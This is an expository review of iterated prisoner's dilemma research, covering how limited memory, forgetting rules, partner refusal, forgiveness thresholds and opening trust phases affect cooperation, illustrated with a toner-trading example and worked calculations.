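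The coin toss does badly when defectors are rare because it removes a defector from memory half the time, although defectors make up far less than half of the new partners a player meets. It does better than random forgetting when defectors are common, because they then make up more than half of new partners but it still removes them only half the time. Çetin and Bingol also found this pattern, with the coin toss becoming the better rule once more than half of the players defect.

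Forgetting the majority sounds sensible, since rare things are often the ones worth noting. It works well while defectors are the minority, because it then amounts to forgetting cooperators first. Once defectors are the majority, players forget them and keep a list of cooperators whom they would have accepted anyway. (One sentence in the 2014 paper has the two cases the wrong way round, but the results follow from the definition of the rule.)

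All of these numbers grow with the population. In a population of 400, again with a tenth defecting, a player that forgets at random would need about 163 memory slots, and one that lists only defectors would need 16 or 17. Listing defectors cuts the memory needed tenfold at both population sizes, but the list still has to grow with the number of defectors. Those 16 or 17 slots are only enough to keep defectors' earnings below the player's own. To refuse every defector it has met, a player needs a slot for each, or 40 in this case.

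### If the agent refuses strangers

The best rule for forgetting depends on what a player does when it doesn't recognise someone. Çetin and Bingol's players always accept strangers, so only their memories of defectors affect what they do. A player that refused everyone it didn't remember as a cooperator would treat known defectors and strangers alike, so it could forget every defector without any loss. It should therefore use all its memory slots for cooperators and forget defectors first, which is the worst rule for Çetin and Bingol's players.

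A cooperator can avoid defectors by keeping either a blocklist of defectors or an allowlist of cooperators. With 10 defectors among 100 players, a complete blocklist takes 10 slots, while an allowlist of every other cooperator takes 89. With 90 defectors, the blocklist takes 90 slots and the allowlist only nine. A cooperator with limited memory should therefore remember the rarer type and assume everyone else is the more common type. Forgetting the majority fails in a population of mostly defectors because players remember the cooperators, as an allowlist requires, but still accept strangers as partners.

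People seem to remember partners in roughly this way. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* (Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens, 2011), 126 participants played ten rounds with each of 20 computer partners, shown as faces with names, for the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Depending on the group, 20, 50 or 80 percent of the partners always defected, and the others played tit-for-tat. The participants did not know that a memory test would follow. After 10 to 15 minutes, and again about a week later, they were asked to pick out their old partners among new faces and say whether each was a cooperator or a defector.

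Both times, participants remembered the rarer type of partner better. They remembered cooperators better when most partners were defectors, which contradicts the idea that people always give priority to cheats. The researchers left out 27 participants who had hardly ever cooperated. Tit-for-tat partners would have retaliated against these participants, so they had seen little difference between the two types.

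Refusing strangers has two drawbacks. If everyone does it from the start, nobody ever plays, so players need some other way to find the first cooperators, such as a trial order or a recommendation. Çetin and Bingol mention recommendations as a subject for later work. Refusing strangers can also make a market look successful because cooperators beat defectors, even though the cooperators earn little. Suppose 90 cooperators each have room to remember only ten others, and they fill it with cooperators who also remember them. Each cooperator then plays in about a tenth of its meetings and averages 0.3 points per meeting, compared with 2.7 if they had all accepted everyone. The cooperators still beat the defectors, and would even with room for only one partner each, because the defectors earn nothing.

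Whether an agent should accept a stranger depends mainly on how much it loses if the stranger cheats. A cooperator earns 3(1 − d) + Sd on average from a single game with a stranger, where d is the share of strangers who are defectors and S is the cooperator's payoff when cheated. If S = 0, this average is never negative, so accepting is always at least as good as refusing. If a tenth of strangers are defectors, refusing is better only when a cheated agent loses more than 27 points, nine times the gain from an honest trade. That threshold falls to 3 points if half are defectors, and to a third of a point if nine tenths are. An agent that expects to meet the same partners again should be somewhat more willing to accept, since a first deal also shows it whom to trade with later.

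### How much of the result depends on the payoffs?

When S = 0, memory lowers defectors' payoffs without raising cooperators' payoffs, so a cooperator has no individual incentive to keep records. If storing records lowered its own payoff at all, it would do better to leave that to the other cooperators.

A buyer who pays for toner and receives an empty box has lost money, so a negative S is more realistic. If the victim of each fraud loses 1 point and half of the population defects, a cooperator with no memory averages 1 point per meeting, while one that refuses every defector averages 1.5, so keeping a record now benefits the cooperator. Under random forgetting, the threshold also rises from 46 to about 54 slots, because each successful fraud now lowers the cooperators' average as well as raising the defectors'. A cooperator that recognised every defector and could replace each refused meeting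 with an honest trade would average 3 points.

The defectors' behaviour also matters. In Çetin and Bingol's model, defectors follow the same refusal rule as cooperators, even though two defectors each miss out on a point when one refuses the other. A self-interested defector would accept every game it was offered.

If defectors never refuse to play, the long-run threshold under random forgetting barely changes when defectors are rare, rising from 41 slots to about 42 with 10 defectors. With 50 defectors it rises from 46 to 60, and with 90 there is no threshold. Even if cooperators remembered everyone, those 90 defectors would average 0.9 points per meeting from playing one another, while cooperators would average 0.3. When defectors never refuse, cooperators can come out ahead only if fewer than three quarters of the players defect. Çetin and Bingol left to future work the case in which cooperators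 and defectors use different rules for forgetting. These figures suggest that different rules for refusing matter at least as much when most players defect.

The exact number of slots also depends on partners being easy to classify, as they are in the 2014 model. Suppose honest partners fail to deliver 5 percent of the time, and an agent blocklists anyone who fails once. After five games with each of 90 honest partners, it would have listed about 20 of them alongside 10 real defectors, so the list would need about 30 slots instead of 10. With fewer, honest partners would push real defectors out of memory. To tell the two apart, the agent would have to keep a count of failures for every partner, including those who had so far behaved well.

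That is hard to combine with forgetting cooperators first. A seller that ships the first two orders and cheats on the third counts as a cooperator until then, so the buyer will forget it before any known defector. If the buyer forgets it before the third order, the seller has lost nothing by starting well and has gained two honest trades. The players in Stanley and colleagues' simulations avoided this problem because they kept a number for every other player, but cheats could still exploit their tolerance.

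### Remembering groups instead of individuals

An agent might need fewer slots if its partners fell into a few recognisable groups. Morozov and Feigel (2026) found in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* that high levels of cooperation can evolve if players' willingness to cooperate varies with their opponent. Players must recognise opponents consistently when they meet again, but need not be related to them, live near them or have an explicit arrangement to return favours.

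In the usual evolutionary model, each player has a single probability of cooperating, whoever the opponent is. Morozov told Nautilus, in *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), that such simulations collapse into general defection within about 500 generations. In his example, two cooperators gain 10 points each and two defectors gain nothing, while a defector who meets a cooperator gains 20 and the cooperator loses 10. In the new model, a player might recognise an opponent as belonging to group two and cheat it, but cooperate with groups one and three.

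In a population of 100 divided into five groups, a player would need five responses, one for each group, instead of 99 entries, one for each other player. Natural selection can favour useful responses even if no player keeps a record of who cheated whom. A group that other players treat well grows quickly. After it takes over, its members prosper if they also cooperate with one another. Otherwise, the population eventually collapses.

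Morozov and Feigel's work therefore adds a way for cooperation to begin with very little memory, but it doesn't lower Çetin and Bingol's threshold. Selection takes many generations to settle which groups a player should trust, whereas a buyer has to learn this from its own orders. The players also cheat groups they distrust, because the game as Morozov describes it has no option to refuse.

Cooperation is not guaranteed either. AlphaGalileo's press release *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* reports that populations repeatedly evolved towards high cooperation over thousands of simulations. It also illustrates two populations over 2,000 generations, one that becomes almost entirely cooperative and one that collapses into defection. Morozov told Nautilus that even a successful group eventually gives way to a new mutant, and the cycle starts again. He left to future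 research the case of players who disguise the features that others recognise them by.

The value of remembering groups depends on how defectors are spread among them. Suppose 100 sellers use five payment services, with 20 sellers on each, and ten of the sellers are defectors. If all ten use the same service, a buyer can avoid them by remembering one name, although it will also turn away ten honest sellers. If each service has two defectors, a seller's service doesn't help the buyer predict whether the seller will deliver, so the buyer needs a memory slot for every defector.

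## Can remembering more make cooperators worse off?

An agent with a better memory can end up with fewer honest partners. Honest sellers sometimes fail to deliver by accident. A buyer that remembers every failure will stop dealing with some of these sellers and learn nothing more about them. A forgetful buyer orders again and may find that the failure was a one-off. The 2014 threshold model leaves this problem out because its cooperators never defect.

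### How one mistake can end a partnership

Suppose the toner buyer refuses any seller that has left at least half of its orders undelivered so far. An honest seller fails to deliver a random share e of its orders. The following calculation shows how likely the buyer is to refuse that seller for good. It is an illustration, not a result from a published study.

If the first order fails, which happens with probability e, the buyer refuses the seller at once. Otherwise the seller has one more success than failures, and the buyer will refuse it if the failures ever catch up. Call the chance of that r. Either the next order fails and the failures have caught up, or it succeeds and they have to catch up twice:

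r = e + (1 − e)r².

For e below one half, the solution that applies is r = e/(1 − e). The total chance of refusal is therefore

e + (1 − e) × e/(1 − e) = 2e.

If honest sellers fail in 10 percent of orders, the buyer eventually refuses 20 percent of these sellers. Nearly all of these refusals come after the first or second order, when a single failure makes up at least half of the record. If payments also fail 10 percent of the time and sellers judge buyers by the same rule, 36 percent of honest pairs eventually stop trading.

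The buyer can protect honest sellers by waiting for three orders before it judges anyone. It then refuses an honest seller only if at least two of the first three orders fail or if the seller's failures later equal its successes. Each has a probability of 2.8 percent, so the chance of refusing an honest seller falls to 5.6 percent. But waiting also lets every defector cheat each buyer three times before it can be refused, so a constant defector now takes 15 points from each buyer instead of 5.

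Psychologists call this kind of one-sided learning the hot stove effect. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner that avoids whatever it rates badly will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. People show a similar bias about trust. In an experiment reported in *Psychological Science*, participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in an economic game. Some participants found out how a person would respond to trust only when they chose to trust that person, and they remained more cynical than participants who always found out.

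### Why memory can evolve away

In their 2016 simulations, Cetin and Bingol let memory and defection evolve together. Each of the 100 players had a memory size (the number of partners it could remember) and a defection rate (its chance of defecting in any round). Both started at random values averaging about half their maximum. Players accepted strangers but refused any remembered partner that had defected in at least half their rounds together. When their memory was full, they forgot cooperators first.

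Each pair of players met about 30 times. A new generation of 100 then replaced the old one, and higher scorers tended to leave more offspring. Each child inherited both traits from one parent, but in 5 percent of births a random value replaced one trait. This process repeated for 500 generations.

With the usual payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, average memory size shrank throughout. Defection became rarer at first, because players still remembered enough partners to isolate defectors. Once their memories became too small for that, defection spread, and the populations ended up with almost no memory or cooperation.

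Cetin and Bingol were surprised that memory declined, since their model imposed no penalty for having it. They attribute the decline to the points players lose by refusing partners. A defector that refuses another defector gives up 1 point. A cooperator with a large memory sometimes refuses partners that nearly always cooperate, because those partners happened to defect early on.

The arithmetic from the toner example gives a rough estimate of how much a cooperator can lose this way. Two cooperators that each defect 10 percent of the time average 2.89 points per round. Over 30 meetings, a player without memory earns about 87 points from such a partner, while a player that remembers everyone earns about 70, assuming the partner never refuses.

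A player gains almost nothing for itself from a larger memory, because with these payoffs refusing a defector only lowers the defector's score. That helps every other player in the competition to reproduce, including cooperators that remember nobody. These forgetful cooperators do best when everyone around them remembers defectors, so they multiply until too few cooperators with good memories remain to keep defectors out. The learners that Schmid and colleagues studied faced a similar conflict between individual and shared interests, though they couldn't refuse to play.

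Memory can still help against defectors when players make mistakes. In *Getting recommendation is not always better*, Cinar and Bingol (2019) simulated 100 players with the same memory size, half of which cooperated 90 percent of the time and half 10 percent. When cooperators relied on their own experience and forgot other cooperators before defectors, they overtook the defectors once they could remember about 30 partners, compared with the rough estimate of 23 for players that never err. Their advantage generally grew with more memory. A larger memory can therefore help cooperators as a group beat defectors while putting an individual cooperator at a disadvantage against more forgetful cooperators.

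### When being cheated costs points

The results changed when Cetin and Bingol made defection harmful. In one set of payoffs, a cheated cooperator lost 7 points and two defectors lost 6 each, while mutual cooperation earned 4 and successful cheating 5. Refusing to play with a defector now spared a player a loss of 6 or 7 points, so players benefited personally from remembering defectors.

In the one run that Cetin and Bingol describe in detail, players with large memories isolated the defectors, and by about generation 20 nearly everyone cooperated. With few defectors left to avoid, large memories mainly led players to refuse partners by mistake, so memories shrank. Defectors returned around generation 50. The few cooperators that still had large memories ("skeptic cooperators") did well again and restored cooperation around generation 60. The cycle repeated until around generation 150, when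 too few skeptics remained to contain the returning defectors, and defection took over.

This time the defectors had large memories too, because they lost 6 points whenever they played one another. A population can stay in this state or escape it and begin another cycle. The dates come from a single run, so they show how a cycle works but not how long cycles usually last.

To find out which payoffs mattered, Cetin and Bingol then set T to 1 and varied two quantities. Their threat factor α is what a player loses when its partner defects instead of cooperating, and their greed factor β is what a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating. The other payoffs are then

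R = 1 − β, P = 1 − α, S = 1 − α − β.

Average memory size jumped from its lowest levels to its highest when α rose above 1, the point where P becomes negative. Memory can shrink even when cheated cooperators lose points. Cetin and Bingol count the donation game, where S is negative but P is 0, among the cases in which it does. In the toner trade, when the buyer reverses its payment and the seller posts an empty box, both have spent some effort and gained nothing, so P is probably slightly negative.

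But larger memories didn't always preserve cooperation. When β was above 0.5, so that cheating a cooperator earned at least twice as much as cooperating with it, cooperation disappeared even though players remembered nearly everyone. Defection also returned when losses were very large. Cetin and Bingol saw no cooperation after 500 generations if α was above 10, or after 2,500 generations if it was above 20. At α = 10, a player loses 9 points when both defect and gains 1 by cheating a cooperator.

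Extreme losses can hurt even cooperators with perfect memories, because a player can refuse a defector only after meeting it. A single defector among 99 such cooperators cheats each of them once, but is never cheated because it can't meet itself. If being cheated once does enough damage, it wipes out everything a cooperator earns from honest partners. Cetin and Bingol calculate that cooperators in this ideal case could withstand an α of more than 2,800. Cooperators in the simulations failed at a much lower α, but those populations also had mistakes, mutations and many defectors at once.

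### Giving doubtful partners another chance

If mistaken refusals are the problem, cooperators could be slower to refuse. Görkem and Bingol (2021), in *Optimism brings accurate perception in iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested this with 50 cooperators and 50 defectors. Each player made the opposite of its usual move 10 percent of the time. Each pair met about 30 times, with the usual payoffs. Defectors accepted every game, but cooperators could refuse. When cooperators met a player they didn't know, they asked the players they remembered about it.

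A cooperator that had seen a partner cooperate c times and defect d times estimated the partner's chance of cooperating as

(c + 1)/(c + d + 2).

The cooperator refused a partner if this estimate was no higher than a threshold. After a single defection the estimate is one third, so a cooperator with a threshold of 0.5 refuses the partner immediately. With a threshold of 0.3, it gives the partner a second chance, but refuses if another defection lowers the estimate to one quarter. When players forgot cooperators first, a threshold of 0.3 worked best at every memory size.

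Görkem and Bingol also tried making cooperators wait for a fixed number of games before they refused anyone on their own evidence. These are the results with a threshold of 0.5 and room for 20 partners:

| | Judge after one game | Judge after three games |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' average score divided by everyone's average | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Times a cooperator mistook another cooperator for a defector | 35,016 | 6,170 |
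| Actual cooperators in memory | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Partners in memory seen as cooperators | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Partners in memory not yet judged | 0 | 8.3 |

Cooperators that judged after one game earned less than 40 percent as much as defectors. Those that waited for three games earned about 30 percent more than defectors, even though the delay benefited every defector. In each run, cooperators had about 73,500 occasions to judge one another, and those that judged after one game were wrong nearly half the time.

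Such a high error rate can't come from the 10 percent of accidental defections alone. Forgetting cooperators first is the best rule when nobody makes mistakes, but here it made players forget the cooperators they had judged correctly and remember those they had mistaken for defectors. Players then passed these misjudgements on to others. Cinar and Bingol had found a similar drop at this memory size among cooperators that asked for recommendations, but not among those that relied on their own experience. The jump from 0.56 to 1.13 therefore probably overstates how much patience would help an agent that consults nobody.

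Random forgetting made forgiveness less important, because players soon forgot their mistaken judgements along with everything else. With random forgetting and limited memory, the best threshold moved back to about 0.5. Waiting also stopped helping when memory was large and cooperators always cooperated and defectors always defected, because one game was enough to identify a partner.

Cooperators could also be too lenient. At a threshold of 0.1, a constant defector can cheat the same partner eight times. Görkem and Bingol found that cooperators who waited longer before judging needed a stricter threshold afterwards, and that a long wait with a very low threshold could ruin the cooperators' results.

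### How much history helps people cooperate

People can also cooperate less when they see more of the past, even if they can't refuse anyone. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students in Beijing play 150 rounds of a social dilemma in groups of eight, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The computer paired them at random in every round without telling them who their partner was, so they couldn't use their own memories. It showed them what they and that partner had done in their last zero to four rounds together, depending on the experimental condition.

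In every version, about half of the first moves were cooperative. Cooperation fell to about 10 percent when students saw no history, but eventually rose above 50 percent when they saw at least one round. Students who saw two rounds cooperated most in the second half of the game, at about 60 percent. Ma and colleagues report that this was significantly higher than with no rounds or with four. That leaves open whether two rounds are better than one or three.

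They suggest that longer histories have two opposing effects. Students who saw a longer run of mutual cooperation were less likely to break it. But past defections reduced their willingness to cooperate more than past cooperation increased it, and a longer history had room for more defections. For the typical player, who mostly responded to what the partner had done, Ma and colleagues fitted the formula

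chance of cooperating = (n/L)^(0.0969L) × (1 − 0.3001^L),

where L is the number of rounds shown and n is how many times the partner cooperated in them. If the partner always cooperated, the chance rises from 70 percent with one round to 91 percent with two and 99 percent with four. If the partner cooperated half the time, it falls from about 80 percent with two rounds to 76 percent with four.

Most pairs of students ended up either always cooperating or always defecting. Pairs stuck in defection were more likely to escape it when they saw only one past round than when they saw two or more. The longer record made escape harder even though the students kept meeting and could see a partner change its behaviour, which a buyer cannot do once it has refused a seller.

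A bad round also takes longer to drop out of a longer record. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) models two partners that respond to an average of each other's recent behaviour. After a single lapse, cooperation recovered within 3 periods if the average covered one period and within 7 if it covered five. If it covered ten, cooperation had still not fully recovered after 15. But the longer average also deterred cheating better.

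Other researchers disagree about whether there is an ideal amount of history. *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel, 2012) modelled players on a network who learned from their own and their neighbours' experience. A memory of about 5 to 10 periods could produce largely cooperative societies, but a longer one was harmful. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reported that longer histories can also erode cooperation among language-model agents.

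By contrast, longer memory helped cooperation in several of the evolutionary models described earlier. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) also found that longer memory helps cooperation, especially when partnerships are likely to continue. In *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), strategies with longer memories spread in games with few players because they were better at invading.

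These evolved strategies could use a longer record to respond more precisely without ever cutting off a partner. Cetin and Bingol's players used their records only to decide whom to refuse, and the students tended to give bad rounds more weight. The harm therefore seems to come from how players use a long record rather than from its length.

### Which mistake does more harm?

An agent that wants to avoid both kinds of mistake, refusing honest partners and accepting defectors, has to decide how much evidence is enough. The earlier calculation for the toner buyer can be extended to compare three rules, again with honest sellers that fail in 10 percent of orders:

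| The buyer refuses a seller when | Honest sellers it eventually refuses | Frauds by a constant defector | Sellers cheating in 60 percent of orders that it eventually refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of its orders have failed | 20% | 1 | All |
| At least half have failed, after three or more orders | 5.6% | 3 | All |
| Görkem and Bingol's estimate is 0.3 or lower | 1% | 2 | About 59% |

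The second-chance rule in the last row loses fewer honest sellers than waiting for three orders, and it lets a constant defector cheat only twice. But about four in ten of the sellers in the last column, which cheat often but not every time, would keep the buyer's business indefinitely.

The best rule also depends on how much the buyer loses to a fraud and how often it expects to return. Suppose the buyer has 30 chances to order from each seller, gains 3 points from a delivery, loses points from a failure and can't replace a seller it refuses. By waiting for three orders, it gets about four more orders with the average honest seller and suffers two more frauds from each constant defector. If a tenth of sellers are defectors, waiting is better unless the buyer loses more than about 18 points per failure. That limit falls to 4.7 points if half are defectors and to 0.6 if nine tenths are. With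 only five chances per seller, the limit is 5.7 points if a tenth are defectors and 0.8 if half are, because an honest seller is worth less to a buyer that will soon stop ordering.

Görkem and Bingol concluded that mistaking a cooperator for a defector is the more dangerous error, since a player that accepts a defector soon discovers its mistake. Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, concluded the opposite. Their players formed groups to contribute to a common pool and used gossip to choose some of the members. Wrongly admitting defectors did much more harm than wrongly excluding cooperators, which did little damage. In groups of four, cooperation survived until listeners misheard nearly half of the good reports as bad.

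The two models probably disagree because they differ in what happens after a cooperator is rejected. In Giardini and Vilone's model, the players choose someone else and the group still produces something. In Görkem and Bingol's model, neither player gets anything from that meeting. Similarly, a buyer loses less by turning away an honest seller when there are many equally good suppliers.

Permanent refusal is riskier still if sellers change. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models a market in which good sellers can turn bad and bad ones good, and all buyers can read earlier buyers' feedback. Suppose 30 percent of sellers are good at any time, a good product is worth 3 points to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and giving up either costs the seller 1 point. A product from a random seller is then worth 0.9 points on average, which is less than the seller's cost. If a seller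 has a bad record, its chance of being good rises over time, but only back towards 30 percent, so no buyer will ever offer enough to cover that cost. Every good seller eventually turns bad for a while and gets a bad record, so in the end nobody trades.

A buyer could discover that a seller has improved by trying it again, but that buyer would bear the risk while later buyers got most of the benefit. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo propose deleting records. Bad records must last long enough to keep most bad sellers out of the market, but not forever. Good records should be deleted sooner, because they take sellers out of the group with no record, and buyers become less willing to try those who remain in it.

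## What if a defector can leave and find a partner who knows nothing?

Honest agents can make it unprofitable to cheat and move on, even if they know nothing about new partners. They withhold cooperation for the first few rounds with every stranger. Each agent then has to remember only its current partner's last move and how long the partnership has lasted, but it loses some of the gains from cooperation every time it starts with a new partner.

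### Cheating and moving on

If every buyer trusts strangers, a toner seller can cheat one buyer, close its account and move on to the next, getting 5 points in every round while honest partners get 3. In a large market, its victims will probably never meet that seller again, so even a perfect memory of the fraud is unlikely to help them.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed a market where either partner can leave after any round and nobody knows a stranger's past. They had in mind workers who shirk, quit and find another employer, and borrowers who default and move to another city. Graser and colleagues later simulated this kind of market.

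If defectors can leave and find partners who know nothing about them, there is provably no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates in the first round. A population where everyone cheats and leaves is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who is about to leave.

In their version of the trust-building phase, all pairs defect for a fixed number of rounds and cooperate from then on, and players leave any partner who breaks this pattern. A cheat can collect T by defecting in the first cooperative round, but it must go through another trust-building phase with its next partner before it can cheat again.

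### How long the opening phase must be

In a donation game, each player can give up 1 point to give their partner b points. Let q be the continuation probability, and suppose everyone defects for the first k rounds with a new partner.

An honest player earns nothing in those rounds and b − 1 points in every later one. A partnership lasts 1/(1 − q) rounds on average, and q^k/(1 − q) of these come after the opening phase. The player's average per round is therefore

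q^k × (b − 1).

A cheat waits until the opening phase is over, cheats in round k + 1 and leaves. It reaches that round with probability q^k, and its partnerships last (1 − q^(k+1))/(1 − q) rounds on average, so it averages

q^k × b(1 − q)/(1 − q^(k+1)).

Cheating doesn't pay if the honest average is at least as high:

b − 1 ≥ b(1 − q)/(1 − q^(k+1)).

Graser and colleagues give the same condition in a different form, b ≥ (1 − q^(k+1))/(q − q^(k+1)). They also show that if b is any smaller, every equilibrium begins with more than k rounds of defection.

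The condition is easier to interpret when written as

(b − 1)(q + q² + … + q^k) ≥ 1.

By cheating, a player saves the 1 point that cooperating would have cost. It then spends k rounds defecting with a new partner, and loses b − 1 points in each of these rounds that its old partnership would have reached. These are the smallest benefits for which the opening phase is long enough:

| Opening rounds of defection | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
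|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.11 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Limit for very long phases | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Without an opening phase, no benefit is large enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. The limits in the last row equal 1/q, and when the benefit is below them, cooperation isn't an equilibrium even if nobody can leave. A long enough opening phase therefore makes cooperation possible in almost every case where it would be possible between partners who had to stay together.

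For other payoffs, the condition is (R − P)(q + q² + … + q^k) ≥ T − R. With the usual points, the powers of q must add up to at least 1, so a single opening round is never enough. Two are enough if q is at least 0.618. These are the average points per round at q = 0.9:

| Opening rounds of defection | Honest player | Player who cheats and leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.89 |
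| 2 | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 1.85 |

Russell, Leung and Turrini derived the same threshold of 0.618 in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026). In their model, two players go back to their first move whenever their moves differ.

For very long partnerships, k must be at least (T − R)/(R − P), which is also Hilbe and colleagues' condition for the all-or-none rule. The deterrent is the same because a cheat goes through k rounds of mutual defection in both cases, with a stranger here and with the partner it cheated under the all-or-none rule.

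### What the opening phase costs

With k opening rounds, honest players lose a share 1 − q^k of the gains from cooperation. At q = 0.9, that is 10 percent with one opening round and 19 percent with two. The loss is much greater when cooperation yields little. At b = 1.2, players need eight opening rounds and lose 57 percent. If partnerships last a hundred rounds on average instead of ten, the same b requires only six opening rounds, and players lose about 6 percent.

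A toner buyer is unlikely to begin with two rounds of mutual fraud, but small trial orders can have the same effect. Suppose each side values what it gets at three times what it gives up, and q = 0.9. By the same reasoning as above, one trial order is enough to deter cheating if it is at most 44 percent of the normal size. At 44 percent, an honest pair loses less than 6 percent of the gains from trade, compared with 10 percent if it doesn't trade in the first round.

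Computer scientists call the opening phase "hazing". Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, studied how to keep it as short as possible in games with many possible moves. When both players always make the same move, the moves can be ranked by how much hazing each one needs first, much as a buyer might place gradually larger orders. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) points out that this ranking no longer works when the players' moves differ, because the same pair of moves may require more hazing for one player than for the other. A buyer and a seller could easily be in this position, since they risk different amounts in each trade.

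Less cooperation is also lost if players differ in how they treat strangers. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara describe a stable mixture in which some players cooperate with strangers at once and others defect for one round before cooperating. When the two types meet, the defector cheats the cooperator and the partnership ends. This risk discourages players from leaving a good partner, so most of them can skip the opening phase. In the economists' numerical example, about 88 percent of the players looking for a partner cooperate immediately.

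Such a mixture is possible only when the gains from cooperation are large. If partnerships last ten rounds on average, the payoff formula requires b to be at least about 6.7. At b = 7, about 76 percent of players in the pool cooperate immediately, and everyone loses 3.5 percent of the gains, compared with 10 percent if all players started by defecting.

Information from former partners can also shorten the phase. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* reports that even letters nobody can verify can do this.

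### Why leaving can help cooperators

Leaving lets defectors escape punishment, but it also lets cooperators escape defectors. To find out which effect is stronger, Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players whose strategies were small automata. An automaton is a set of states, each with an action (cooperate, defect or leave) and rules for which state follows each of the partner's possible moves. For example, a strategy that opens with one round of defection needs three states. The player defects in the first, cooperates in the second for as long as its partner does, and leaves in the third.

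Players with higher payoffs had more offspring, and mutations changed the automata by adding, removing or reconnecting states. The researchers ran the simulations with and without the option to leave, for values of b from 1 to 6 and continuation probabilities from 0.01 to 0.95. When players could leave, cooperation was at least as common in every case, and on average 42 percent more common. The researchers caution against giving the exact figure much weight, because it depends on the range of b they chose. The difference would have been larger if they had stopped at b = 5 and smaller if they had stopped at b = 7.

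Part of the explanation is that leaving sorts players by behavior, even if nobody remembers former partners. Suppose a fifth of the population always defects and never leaves. Everyone else defects once, then cooperates, and leaves any partner who defects after the first round. At q = 0.9, the cooperators spend only about 8 percent of their rounds with defectors, while defectors spend about 70 percent of theirs with one another. If nobody could leave, both figures would be 20 percent. Cooperators who find each other stay together, so the pool of players looking for partners fills up with defectors.

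When defectors are rare, they earn less against grim-trigger players than against players who leave. A grim-trigger player keeps the defector occupied and gives it nothing after the first defection, whereas a player who leaves frees it to cheat someone else. But for the cheated player, leaving is nearly always better. With b = 3 and q = 0.9, staying to punish earns more than leaving only if constant defectors make up over 95 percent of the pool. At that share, defectors already earn more than either kind of cooperator.

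The option to leave also helps cooperation start. In a population where everyone defects, a player that leaves after one round does as well as the others, so such players can become common by chance. Once these players are common, a new type that defects in the first round, stays and then cooperates can spread, because only partners of its own type stay with it. This can happen no matter how short partnerships usually are. If players can't leave, a population of defectors can start cooperating only if partnerships are likely enough to continue.

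*Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018) reports an experiment in which people cooperated much more when both players had to consent to a partnership and could form long-lasting pairs. When participants could also chat, promises helped them start and keep partnerships.

### Learning to avoid defectors whose last move is visible

Agents won't necessarily find a cooperative equilibrium on their own, even when one exists. Researchers have tested whether they do using Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring in each situation. It improves these estimates by trial and error, and nobody tells it to cooperate.

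In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), such agents chose a partner every round after seeing everyone's latest move, and the chosen partner couldn't refuse. Agents first learned to defect, then to pick recent cooperators and exploit them. The cooperators learned to retaliate, and after about 15,000 training episodes most games ended in mutual cooperation, with tit-for-tat the most common strategy. Agents paired at random learned only to defect.

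When agents could see only a potential partner's latest move, they were less likely to choose a tit-for-tat agent that had just retaliated against a defector, because that retaliation was itself a defection.

In Leung and Turrini (2024), *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, agents got random partners but could leave them. Many learned to combine tit-for-tat with a rule called Out-for-Tat, which is to leave a partner that defects and stay with one that cooperates. These agents, too, could see a new partner's last move, even if it had made that move against another agent, so when an agent defected and then left, its next partner could see that it had defected.

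Agents that had only their own experience did much worse. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) gave each of 30 agents enough memory to store every other agent's last move against it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20 percent under the original learning procedure. It rose above 40 percent when both partners learned from each choice, rather than only the one who had chosen. When one randomly selected agent also watched each game and remembered what it saw, mutual cooperation exceeded 90 percent.

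So a memory with room for every agent was not enough for these learners. This is consistent with Çetin and Bingol's threshold, because their cooperators knew from the start how to use their memory and could refuse known defectors. The learners had to discover a strategy while the other agents were changing theirs, and they couldn't refuse an agent that chose them.

Seeing more of a partner's history can even slow learning. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), 32 agents saw the last one, five or ten moves of every possible partner. Cooperation ended at about the same level in all three cases, but agents that saw only one move reached it sooner. A longer history helped defectors tell agents that always cooperate from those that retaliate, and so exploit the ones that always cooperate.

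Son and colleagues then told agents who their opponents were. Mutual cooperation fell below 30 percent with one visible move but stayed above 50 percent with five or ten. They explain that an agent that knows identities can learn a separate response to each opponent. A defector has to learn only how to treat the victim it selects, while a cooperator that many agents choose must learn to retaliate against each defector separately. With a longer history, agents relied less on identity and more on behaviour, so they could apply what they had learned from one defector to others.

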